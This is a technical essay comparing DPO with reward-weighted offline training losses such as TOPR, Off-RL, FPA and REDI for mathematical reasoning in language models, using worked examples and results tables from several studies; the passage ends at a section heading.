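Suppose a problem has only one correct solution, A, which is paired with a wrong solution, B. C stands for all other solutions, which are also wrong. The table shows two policies that training might produce.

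| Policy | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (wrong, not in the pair) | A's probability divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1 |
| First outcome | 64% | 16% | 20% | 4 |
| Second outcome | 20% | 5% | 75% | 4 |

Both outcomes have the same margin and therefore the same DPO loss, but the model is right 64% of the time in the first and 20% in the second. TOPR's objective, computed from A and B alone, is 0 at the start, 0.43 for the first outcome and 0.07 for the second. It is higher for the first outcome because the term for a correct answer drops when that answer loses probability. But the second outcome still scores slightly above the start, so TOPR can also reward a harmful change if the data leaves out the answers that gain probability.

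Unlike the DPO loss, TOPR's objective is a lower bound on expected reward when the data covers all answers and no wrong answer has become more likely than it was at the start. Here $\mu$ is an answer's probability under the model that generated the data, and $r$ is the ratio of its current probability to $\mu$. A correct answer contributes $\mu(1+\log r)$ to the objective, which is never more than $\mu r$, its true contribution to expected reward. A wrong answer with a ratio below 1 contributes exactly its true amount.

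It's unclear whether displacement explains the result on GSM8K, because Le Roux and colleagues don't report how the likelihood of correct solutions changed during DPO. The best supporting evidence is that Pang and colleagues got a large gain on GSM8K by adding a likelihood term to DPO, and TOPR has such a term built in. But displacement can't be the only problem, because plain DPO failed to help on MATH in Pang and colleagues' study even though no displacement occurred there.

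### One weight for two responses

DPO scales the gradients of both responses in a pair by the same weight, while TOPR gives each response its own weight. The table compares these weights, with beta at 0.1, for a pair in which the correct response keeps its original probability and the wrong one becomes less likely.

| Fall in the wrong answer's probability | DPO's weight on both answers | TOPR's weight on the wrong answer | TOPR's weight on the correct answer |
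|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.44 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 0.33 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1 million times | 0.20 | $10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| $10^{10}$ times | 0.09 | $10^{-10}$ | 1 |

These figures are calculated from the two published gradients, not measured in the experiment. They leave out the factor of beta in DPO's gradient, which scales both responses equally.

If the probability of a 300-token wrong answer falls by a factor of $10^{10}$, the probability of each token falls by about 7% on average. At that point, TOPR has in effect stopped pushing the wrong answer down and only trains the model to imitate the correct one. DPO still gives the two answers equal weight, but that weight is less than a fifth of its starting value. DPO may therefore keep lowering the probability of steps that the wrong answer shares with good solutions, while the model learns less from the correct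 answer.

Changing beta doesn't solve this, because DPO gives both answers in a pair the same weight. With beta at 1, the weight in the last row would be about $10^{-10}$, as in TOPR, but it would apply to the correct answer too, so DPO would stop learning from the pair. With beta at 0.01, the weight would be 0.44, and DPO would keep pushing the wrong answer down almost as hard as at the start.

DPO's weight may have fallen even less in the actual experiment. Le Roux and colleagues divided the loss by the length of the answer but don't explain how they did this for a pair of answers. If they divided each log probability inside the DPO loss, a drop in probability by a factor of $10^{10}$ over 300 tokens would lower the pair's weight only from 0.5 to 0.498 at a beta of 0.1.

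In other runs, truncated and ordinary importance sampling both roughly matched TOPR when correct answers were plentiful, as they were in the comparison with DPO, so TOPR's constant weight of 1 on correct answers probably wasn't why it beat DPO. All three methods weight each answer independently of the others, and they reduce a wrong answer's weight proportionally as its probability falls.

Huo and colleagues got their best results by weakening the push only on remote wrong answers, which also suggests that separate weights matter. But importance sampling and TOPR also differ from DPO in using every answer without pairing, so separate weights are a likely but unproven cause of the gap. Training TOPR on only the answers in DPO's pairs would be a cleaner test.

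### Problems that yield no pairs

DPO needs at least one correct and one wrong solution to a problem. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all 16 samples will be wrong and the problem will yield no pair. If the model solves it 1% of the time, the chance is 85%. Problems that the model solves 95% or 99% of the time are equally likely to yield no pair, because all the samples may be correct. Pairing thus removes many of the hardest and easiest problems, while TOPR uses them all.

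Pairing also changes how much weight each solution gets within the remaining problems. If a problem has 15 correct solutions and one wrong one, DPO can use all the correct ones only by pairing each with the same wrong solution. It then pushes that solution down 15 times in one pass, while TOPR pushes it down once.

The discarded problems could matter, because much of TOPR's advantage over training on correct answers alone came from problems that the model rarely or never solved. But when all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong, there is no correct solution to imitate. A model trained with TOPR can still learn to avoid mistakes, such as leaving out the required phrase, but not how to solve the problem.

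There is also evidence that discarding such problems can help. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems using REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1. Leaving out problems with only wrong answers substantially raised the reward during training, while leaving out problems with only correct answers made little difference. Leaving out both kinds raised the average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 24.2% to 28.5%, and from 53.9% to 56.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

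Xiong and colleagues suggest that groups of wrong answers produce noisy, misleading gradients. Unlike in the DPO comparison, they regularly sampled new answers, so the data never became very old, and they took only four answers per problem. With four samples, a problem that the model solves 30% of the time has a 24% chance of yielding only wrong answers, compared with 0.3% with 16 samples. Their filter therefore removed many problems of moderate difficulty, whereas Le Roux and colleagues' pairing would have lost mostly very easy or very hard ones. Still, if removing problems with only wrong answers helped REINFORCE, their absence is unlikely to be the main reason DPO falls behind.

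Problems for which every sampled response is wrong can still be useful if the reward distinguishes between the responses. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) sampled six responses per problem, kept the groups in which all six were wrong, and had a judge model grade their reasoning steps. Offline reinforcement learning on these responses improved the model's reasoning. A developer could also use the grades to form DPO pairs, choosing the better of two wrong solutions as the preferred response. The loss of information therefore comes from combining pairs with right-or-wrong labels, not from pairing alone.

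Researchers can remove this difference by giving every method only the problems that have both correct and incorrect answers. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, training a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 2,069 problems with 32 solutions each. DPO and TOPR both outperformed training on the correct solutions alone, which lowered the starting model's score on the 2024 AIME by 7.5%. DPO can therefore benefit from wrong answers even when it can't use the problems that pairing discards.

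### When the model cannot represent the ideal policy

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A real language model may be unable to, because the probabilities of all its responses depend on the same limited set of parameters. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that it can't match the process that generated its data.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then learns the implicit reward that best fits the preferences on average, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The result can therefore change with the mix of pairs, even if every preference follows the Bradley–Terry model and the data is unlimited.

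Their example has one prompt and three responses, called "best", "fair" and "worst" here, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to

$$\text{fair}: e^{\theta},\qquad \text{best}: e^{-\theta},\qquad \text{worst}: 1$$

At the start, $\theta$ is 0, each response has a probability of one third, and the average reward is 1. Raising $\theta$ shifts probability from the best response to the fair one, and lowering it does the opposite. No value of $\theta$ ranks the best response first and the fair one second.

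With beta at 1, the implicit reward is $\theta$ for the fair response and $-\theta$ for the best one, relative to the worst. Each pair of responses would fit the true rewards at a different value of $\theta$:

| Pair | True difference in reward | Value of $\theta$ that fits | Comparisons in unbalanced data | Comparisons in balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair and worst | 1 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
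| Best and worst | 2 | −2 | 5 | 10 |
| Best and fair | 1 | −0.5 | 5 | 10 |

DPO has to find a compromise. In the unbalanced data, most comparisons are between the fair and worst responses, and these pull $\theta$ upwards:

| Training | $\theta$ | Fair | Best | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, unbalanced data | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
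| DPO, balanced data | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, either dataset | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.20 |

On the unbalanced data, DPO makes the best response the least likely of the three and leaves the policy worse than before training. The preferences are sound, because people would still prefer the best response in most comparisons that include it. IPO and DPO-Positive fail in the same way, though they change the policy less, and both end with an average reward of 0.97.

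Weighting responses by reward doesn't automatically prevent this. The 60 unbalanced comparisons contain 120 responses, of which 55 are fair, 55 worst and 10 best. At the start, raising $\theta$ slightly increases the log probability of the fair response and lowers that of the best one by the same amount. With rewards as weights, the fair responses have a total weight of 55 and the best ones 20, so the update raises $\theta$, which is also the wrong direction. Importance sampling would correct the imbalance by giving more weight to the response that the data underrepresents. TOPR wouldn't, because it gives full weight to every response whose reward isn't negative.

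The GSM8K comparison avoided this problem for TOPR because the starting model wrote the solutions, so each appeared about as often as that model would produce it. Forming pairs changed those frequencies for DPO. Misspecification could therefore have contributed to DPO's deficit, but Le Roux and colleagues didn't vary the mix of pairs to test this. The one-parameter policy is also an extreme case. Llama 3 8B can adjust its responses far more independently, and the example doesn't show how large the effect would be there.

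Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) give a more general analysis in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They prove that if the reward is exact but the policy is limited, RLHF finds the best policy available, while DPO may not. If the reward model is poor and the policy is flexible, DPO can do better. They tested both cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a version of DPO that compares newly sampled responses. RLHF did better with an exact reward and the first half of the policy's layers frozen, and DPO did better when they restricted the reward model instead.

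A program that checks GSM8K answers gives a nearly exact reward, so this theory favours reward-based training there. But the theory is about RLHF, which keeps generating responses from the policy, and doesn't show that TOPR would have the same advantage on a fixed dataset.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. For $n$ pairs, it minimises

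$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c)-\hat r(y_r)+\delta_c-\delta_r\big)+\lambda\left\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{y}\delta_y\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right\|^2$$

The offsets help the implicit rewards fit preferences that the policy alone can't represent. Without the second term, a penalty with strength $\lambda$, the offsets could fit every preference by themselves and leave the policy with nothing to learn. The penalty pushes them towards values that wouldn't change the RLHF solution. When $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference model, that solution depends on the rewards only through a sum like the one in the penalty, so offsets that make the sum zero don't affect it.

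In the three-response example, this condition forces the fair and best responses to have the same offset. The difference between their implicit rewards then depends on $\theta$ alone and matches the true difference only at $\theta=-0.5$. At that value, the implicit rewards relative to the worst response are −0.5 for the fair response and 0.5 for the best. Adding an offset of 1.5 to both gives the true rewards, 1 and 2. All three pairs then fit exactly, so their frequencies no longer matter.

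AuxDPO matches RLHF only approximately when beta is small. With beta at 1, which reproduces the paper's DPO results, the exact RLHF optimum is near $\theta=-1$, with an average reward of about 1.4. AuxDPO moves the policy toward that optimum but stops about halfway.

Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. The training data was either general preference pairs from UltraFeedback or pairs of correct and incorrect MMLU-Pro options, with a fifth of the questions held out for testing.

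| Training | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro pairs | Mathematics questions only, after training on MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 25.4% | 11.8% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% | 29.0% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% | 30.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% | 30.8% |

AuxDPO gained most when the training data differed from the test data. On mathematics questions with matching training data, it beat DPO by less than two points. With smaller models, its lead was clear when only the last layer or a small set of added parameters was trained. This fits the theory, since misspecification should be worse when fewer parameters are trained.

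The extra term takes a lot of memory because it needs the reference model's gradients for the responses in each batch. On most of the GPUs in the 8-billion-parameter runs, AuxDPO reserved about 81 GiB, compared with 26 GiB for DPO. Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO only with other preference losses, so their results don't show whether correcting misspecification would make DPO perform as well as TOPR.

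## Do other experiments find the same gap?

Five other studies trained models with DPO and with a reward-weighted method on the same pool of stored answers, but none included TOPR. DPO usually scored lower, by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points, though in one study it scored much higher. Reward weighting's largest leads come from studies that report no tuning of DPO or gave it worse training pairs.

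### DPO against a simple reward-weighted loss

Oh and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison. They had the model being trained write eight solutions to each of the 12,000 MATH training problems, then dropped every problem whose solutions were all correct or all wrong, so every method learned from the same problems. One possible reason DPO did worse than TOPR is that pairing discards many of the easiest and hardest problems, but that can't explain a gap in this comparison.

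Their reward-weighted baseline, Off-RL, maximises the average of

$$R(y)\,\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The exponent turns the probability of the whole solution into the geometric mean of its token probabilities. In the gradient, this mean becomes the solution's weight:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\,R(y)\,\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

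As a solution becomes less likely, its weight therefore shrinks, whether it is correct or wrong.

Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each method at four learning rates. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move in each step. The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 38.8% before this training.

| Learning rate | DPO | Off-RL |
|---|---|---|
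| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.9 | 39.5 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 39.2 | 43.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 47.9 | 46.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 34.6 | 36.8 |

Off-RL leads by 4.6 points at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but DPO leads by 1.6 points at 5 × 10⁻⁶. A researcher who tried only one rate could have reported either method as the better one. Beta mattered much less. DPO scored between 44.8 and 47.9 for beta values from 0.05 to 0.3.

With both methods at their best rate, DPO averaged 47.0 and Off-RL 46.7 over three training runs, a difference well within the variation between runs. Results on other models were mixed. Off-RL led 47.4 to 45.6 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the two tied at 29.7 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In code generation, Off-RL led slightly, 40.9 to 40.2, over three runs.

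A shared learning rate can produce a gap between methods by itself. This matters for the TOPR result because Le Roux and colleagues trained every method at 5 × 10⁻⁷, the lowest rate in the table, where DPO gained almost nothing. The rate may have been less unsuitable in the TOPR experiment, which used different models and a different training setup, since DPO did improve Llama 3 8B there.

The same study tested two of the repairs for likelihood displacement. On Qwen3-4B-Base, plain DPO scored 47.9. DPO with an added likelihood term scored 45.3 at the best of four strengths, and DPO-Positive scored 44.9 at the best of three. The published sweeps vary the strength of each repair but not its learning rate. DPO-Positive did beat plain DPO by 1.6 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it lowered the score from 29.6 before training to 25.0.

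### Future Policy Approximation

Off-RL's weights shrink slowly because of the exponent. Suppose the tokens of a 300-token wrong solution have an average probability of 0.9, and the probability of the whole solution then falls by a factor of $10^{10}$. TOPR's weight drops from 1 to $10^{-10}$, but Off-RL's drops only from 0.90 to 0.83. By then, training against the wrong solution may have suppressed steps that correct solutions share.

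Oh and colleagues found that correct and wrong solutions both became less likely under Off-RL, so likelihood displacement isn't confined to losses that compare pairs. This fall in likelihood also reduces the weight on correct solutions, so the model learns less from them. When training continued for much longer than usual, accuracy dropped sharply after about 14,000 steps.

Their remedy, Future Policy Approximation (FPA), replaces the current probability in the weight with a forecast. Language models tend to keep moving in roughly the same direction during this kind of training, so FPA extends the change in each token's logit beyond its current value. If $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the logit under the reference model and $h_\theta$ the current one, the forecast is

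$$\hat h=h_\theta+\lambda\,(h_\theta-h_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$\lambda$ controls how far ahead FPA forecasts, and $\lambda=0$ gives Off-RL. In a simplified case where each token of the same wrong solution has only one alternative, a fall in token probability from 0.9 to 0.83 produces a forecast of about 0.6 with $\lambda=2$. The wrong solution then gets a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.83, so the push against it weakens sooner. The forecast affects only the size of the update, and the current model still determines its direction.

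The forecasts were fairly accurate. Oh and colleagues compared a model after 5,000 steps with the same run after 20,000 steps and found a KL divergence of 12.69. With a forecast at $\lambda=2$, the divergence was 0.67.

| Model | Before training | DPO | Off-RL | FPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8 | 47.9 | 46.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6 | 45.6 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |

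Over three runs on Qwen3-4B-Base, FPA averaged 50.9, almost four points above DPO. This is the strongest evidence that a reward-weighted method can beat a tuned DPO on a model's own stored samples. The lead depends on $\lambda$, which Oh and colleagues chose on held-out problems. On this model, FPA beat DPO's 47.9 with $\lambda$ at 1 or 2 but fell slightly short at 0.5, 5, 10 and 20.

The ablations suggest that timing matters more than the overall weight on wrong solutions. Halving the reward for wrong solutions from −1 to −0.5 throughout training gave 45.1, worse than ordinary Off-RL. Using the forecast only for wrong solutions gave 47.9, while using it only for correct ones caused a collapse to 18.6. There, correct solutions were losing probability, so the forecast predicted a further fall and cut their weight.

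Adding a KL penalty to Off-RL raised its score to 48.4, slightly above DPO's. This version of the penalty averages over the reference model's answers, so it is equivalent to imitating those answers, both right and wrong. Arnal and colleagues' lowered baseline stabilises training in the same way.

### Answers from a stronger model

In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 78,000 correct solutions, which taught it DeepSeek-R1's style. They then continued training it with several losses, each on the same 53,000 pairs of correct and wrong solutions.

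Their own loss, REDI, treats the two solutions in a pair separately:

$$-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|}+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{|y_r|}$$

This is a length-adjusted version of the "unlikelihood" loss that Rafailov and colleagues tested. The weight on wrong solutions is $\alpha$. Xu and colleagues preferred $\alpha=0.8$, which gives correct solutions 56% of the total weight. Arnal and colleagues' recommended baseline implies a similar share, 55%, on a question the model solves half the time.

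| Training | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41.9 |
| Then DPO | 47.2 |
| Then REDI with $\alpha=1$ | 47.7 |
| Then REDI with $\alpha=0.8$ | 48.3 |

REDI's lead of 1.1 points over DPO is small and only moderately certain, since the standard errors are 0.3 to 0.4 points. Those errors include variation from sampling answers but not variation between training runs. Xu and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint for each method and tuned the settings on MATH-500, one of the five benchmarks.

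DPO came this close only after careful tuning. The best setting had a beta of 0.001, a hundredth of the usual value, and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. At such a low beta, the pair weight hardly falls. If the chosen solution's probability stayed the same, the probability of each token in a 5,000-token wrong solution would have to drop by 36% on average for the weight to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The best version of DPO was therefore close to REDI with $\alpha=1$, which explains why the two scored almost the same.

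A low beta also removes DPO's protection against drifting too far from the reference model. In runs that started with similar step sizes, a beta of 0.001 gave the highest peak on MATH-500, at 80.9%. Training then collapsed, and both chosen and rejected solutions became much less likely. A beta of 0.1 was stable but peaked at 78.3%. REDI had the same trade-off. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it collapsed with full weight on wrong solutions ($\alpha=1$) but stayed stable when that weight was reduced to 0.8, which made faster training possible.

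### Larger gaps with weaker DPO baselines

*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap using the model's own answers. Each model wrote eight solutions to each of 3,000 problems from MATH or 4,000 from NuminaMath, a larger collection. Reward-Informed Fine-Tuning (RIFT) gives correct solutions a reward of 1 and raises their log probability. It gives wrong solutions a reward of −0.2 and lowers their probability rather than their log probability, so that the loss can't fall without limit. The table gives averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

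| Model | Training problems | DPO | RIFT | Share of the model's solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 31.0 | 37.0 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 40.7 | 48.7 | 71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 41.6 | 44.3 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 35.8 | 37.7 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | NuminaMath | 46.7 | 48.8 | 33% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | NuminaMath | 41.6 | 42.9 | 64% |

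The way Liu and colleagues built preference pairs put the DPO baseline at a serious disadvantage. They paired each of the model's solutions with the reference solution from the dataset, rather than pairing the model's correct solutions with its wrong ones. They preferred the model's solution if it was correct and the reference solution otherwise. So whenever the model's solution was correct, DPO trained the model to make a correct reference solution less likely.

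The last column of the table shows how often this could happen. For each model, DPO was closer to RIFT on NuminaMath, where the model was right less often and fewer pairs had this flaw. The flawed pairs probably account for part of the gap, but this isn't proof, because the datasets differ in other ways too. KTO, which needs no pairs, scored 35.8 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, much closer to RIFT's 37.0 than to DPO's 31.0. Liu and colleagues trained DPO and RIFT at the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁶, and report no sweep for either.

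It is also unclear how much RIFT learns from wrong solutions. Its formula weights a wrong solution by the probability of the entire text, without adjusting for length. For 300 tokens with an average probability of 0.9, the weight is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the wrong solution would have almost no effect. TOPR avoids this by dividing by the solution's original probability, which makes the weight start at 1. If RIFT's code follows the formula, the method is close to training on correct solutions alone. Making the negative reward four times larger changed the average by only 0.3 points, which fits this interpretation.

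In the paper, RIFT beat training on correct solutions, by 11.4 points on MATH with the smallest model. However, that baseline used a learning rate five times higher and different training code, so the wrong solutions may not explain the difference.

*Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports even wider gaps in conversations. Over three turns, a simulated user asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve a problem, encouraged it to think more deeply and then asked for a final answer. GPT-4o's rating of the whole conversation served as the reward.

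The study has two reward-weighted methods. ReFit multiplies the log probability of the model's turns by the conversation's rating, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It gives a poor conversation a small weight but never pushes its probability down. SWiFt takes three conversations about the same question, subtracts their average rating from each rating and divides by the standard deviation, so conversations rated below average get negative weights. If the three ratings are 8, 6 and 4, the weights are 1, 0 and −1.

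| Test | DPO | ReFit | SWiFt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC), with written reasoning | 64.7% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| Science questions (ARC), without | 63.8% | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| Database queries (CoSQL), without | 28.3% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Mathematics tutoring (MathDial), with | 14.7% | 8.7% | 19.3% |
| Mathematics tutoring (MathDial), without | 21.0% | 6.0% | 9.7% |

SWiFt was more accurate than DPO in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was MathDial without written reasoning, where DPO scored more than twice as high.

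This DPO baseline is hard to interpret because Mukherjee and colleagues trained it only on final answers, to show what a model can learn without the preceding conversation. A second baseline, trained with DPO on each turn, did no better on ARC (64.0% with written reasoning), so the missing conversation can't be the whole explanation. The paper lists a learning rate and number of passes for ReFit and SWiFt but not for DPO.

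DPO also made the model worse at formatting its answers. On ARC, the model put its reasoning inside the required tags 75% of the time before training, 98% after SWiFt and 9% after DPO. Still, DPO trailed on ARC by about as much when no tags were required. Before training, the model scored 27.7% on MMLU with written reasoning, close to the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a final answer in the expected form. Some of the improvement from training may therefore reflect better formatting.

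### When DPO came out ahead

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, found the reverse of the TOPR result. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on solutions from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DPO reached 93.5% on GSM8K, while supervised fine-tuning and the reward-weighted losses scored 87–88%. DPO again led by 5 to 7 points on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

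A separate re-run included the original model without further training, as well as online GRPO and its variant DAPO, which learn from answers the model generates during training. "Offline GRPO" here means a loss that compares answers to the same question, as GRPO does, but uses stored answers.

| Training | AIME 2026 problems solved, out of 30 | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 94.0% |
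| DPO | 4 | 94.2% |
| Online DAPO | 5 | 93.3% |
| Online GRPO | 6 | 93.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 87.6% |
| Offline GRPO | 2 | 87.3% |

DPO beat the reward-weighted losses mainly because it left the model's ability on GSM8K intact. The model's score changed by about three of the 1,319 problems after DPO training, so the original model would also have beaten the models trained with reward-weighted losses. The AIME scores are too noisy to add much. The DPO-trained model solved nine of the 30 problems in the first run and four in the re-run, compared with five for the original model.

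Three differences in training make the comparison even less direct. DPO's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the other methods', because training diverged at higher rates. DPO also had only about 1,800 pairs, while the other methods had 75,000 solutions. With 32 examples per step, the 1,000 steps before testing covered DPO's pairs about 18 times but less than half of the solutions. Finally, another model wrote all the answers, so any method that imitated them pulled the student towards that model's way of writing. The student was already very good at GSM8K, so its accuracy had more room to fall than to rise.

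The reward-weighted losses in this study were also mostly imitation. The formula that Nikolich and colleagues give for RIFT, which differs from Liu and colleagues' loss, multiplies the imitation loss by $1-\lambda r$, so a wrong solution with a reward of 0 keeps its full weight. Their offline GRPO weights each solution by its reward minus the average for the problem, plus 0.1. If all four solutions to a problem are correct, each gets a weight of 0.1 and the model imitates them all. Such problems were probably common, because 75,000 solutions at four per problem cover about 19,000 problems, and these yielded only about 1,800 pairs.

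### What the weights show

Nikolich and colleagues also compared how each method changed the model's weights. They used LoRA, which here meant training small matrices added to the attention layers, so the product of these matrices is the full change. The cosine between two changes is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Supervised fine-tuning, training on correct solutions alone, and a version of RIFT produced almost the same change, with cosine similarities of about 0.97. Offline GRPO's change had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with this group, and DPO's about 0.06. DPO's change was also about 13 times smaller than that of supervised fine-tuning. DPO's change probably went in a different direction because both solutions in a DPO pair came from the same outside model, so subtracting one gradient from the other removes much of the push to imitate that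 model's style.

A low cosine doesn't prove that two models behave differently. Two runs of supervised fine-tuning with different random seeds had a cosine as low as 0.07, yet averaging their changes worked about as well as using either alone. Comparing the main output directions is more reliable. These agreed almost perfectly between seeds, at 0.99, but only weakly between DPO and the other offline methods, at 0.11. The learning rate explains some of the difference, since changing it tenfold was enough to reduce the cosine between two supervised fine-tuning runs to about 0.55.

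Nikolich and colleagues also gradually blended the RIFT and DPO models and report a barrier between them, meaning that blends do worse than either model. But the three losses they report increase steadily towards the DPO model, from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64, so they don't show such a barrier. The test measures how likely a model is to give the bare answer immediately after the question, so it also penalises DPO for writing longer solutions.

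Online GRPO changed the model about a tenth as much as supervised fine-tuning did, and in an almost perpendicular direction (cosine 0.025). Like DPO, it kept GSM8K accuracy near the starting level. This supports the idea that imitating another model's solutions caused the accuracy losses, and that DPO avoided them by changing the model only slightly and in a different direction.

### Which conditions predict a loss for DPO?

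The table shows each reward-weighted method's lead over DPO in percentage points. A negative number means DPO did better. The first two rows are three-run averages for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Method | Who wrote the answers | Conditions for DPO | Lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-RL | The model being trained | Tuned | −0.3 |
| FPA | The model being trained | Tuned | 3.9 |
| REDI | DeepSeek-R1 | Tuned | 1.1 |
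| RIFT | The model being trained | No reported sweep; some correct solutions rejected | 1.3 to 8.0 |
| SWiFt | The model being trained | Settings not reported | −11.3 to 37.5 |
| Offline GRPO | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | A tenth of the learning rate and far fewer examples | −6.9 |

The best predictor of the gap's size is whether DPO was tuned. Where researchers searched for good DPO settings, simple reward-weighted losses led on average by about one point or not at all. Off-RL led by more on one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the gap was 1.8 points. A large gap against an untuned DPO is therefore weak evidence against DPO's objective.

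The source of the answers matters mostly because any method that raises the probability of correct answers with a constant weight also teaches the style of whoever wrote them. This helped the 1.5-billion-parameter student learn from DeepSeek-R1 but hurt Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which already scored near the top on GSM8K. A model's own samples avoid this problem, so reward-weighted methods are more likely to outperform constant-weight methods when trained on them.

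Oh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a dataset of solution steps that it hadn't written. DPO scored 44.2, Off-RL 44.8 and FPA 47.3, all lower than with the model's own solutions. DPO's drop was larger than Off-RL's but smaller than FPA's, so the harm from outside data wasn't specific to DPO. This dataset also labeled steps instead of whole solutions, which may account for some of the change.

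Drift is the hardest condition to judge, because none of these studies varied it while holding everything else fixed. With small updates, DPO keeps the model close to its starting point and can do little harm or good. With larger updates, the push on wrong answers starts to damage correct ones, and a method that weakens this push early has an advantage. FPA's four-point lead over a tuned DPO fits this explanation. TOPR weakens the push much faster, and its lead may have the same cause, but finding out how much of that lead remains would require a learning-rate sweep for both methods.

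## Why is reasoning hard to teach from preferences between whole answers?

A wrong solution to a mathematics problem usually contains correct steps too, and a preference between whole answers doesn't identify the step that caused the failure. Finding that step is called credit assignment. A preference also records only which answer is better, not whether either is correct. Researchers have blamed both limitations for DPO's weak results on reasoning.

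### A solution with one wrong step

In one GSM8K problem, Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much. How much more does she need? Suppose a preference pair contains these two solutions:

| Step | Chosen solution | Rejected solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Betty has 100 ÷ 2 = 50. | Betty has 100 ÷ 2 = 50. |
| 2 | Her grandparents give 2 × 15 = 30. | Her grandparents give 2 × 15 = 30. |
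| 3 | She now has 50 + 15 + 30 = 95. | She now has 50 + 30 = 80. |
| 4 | She needs 100 − 95 = 5. | She needs 100 − 80 = 20. |

The only mistake in the rejected solution is in step 3, which leaves out the parents' $15. Steps 1 and 2 are correct, and step 4 subtracts correctly from the wrong total. DPO applies a single pair weight to the whole solution, so it lowers the probability of the correct steps along with the wrong one.

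In this pair, steps 1 and 2 are not damaged. Up to "50 +", the two solutions have the same tokens in the same contexts, so the upward and downward pushes on those tokens cancel. Step 4 also begins with the same words in both solutions, but those words follow different totals, so the pushes don't cancel exactly.

Few pairs start with such a long stretch of identical text. If two independent samples agree on each next token 90% of the time, only 12% of pairs still match after 20 tokens. If the chosen solution began "Half of 100 is 50", DPO would raise the probability of that wording and lower the probability of the rejected solution's "Betty has 100 ÷ 2 = 50", although both express the same correct step.

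DPO doesn't necessarily push hardest against the mistake in a rejected answer, because the slope of a token's log probability with respect to its logit is larger when the token is unlikely. A harmless but unusual word with a probability of 0.1 has a slope of 0.9, while a wrong number with a probability of 0.4 has a slope of 0.6.

### Eight times the data

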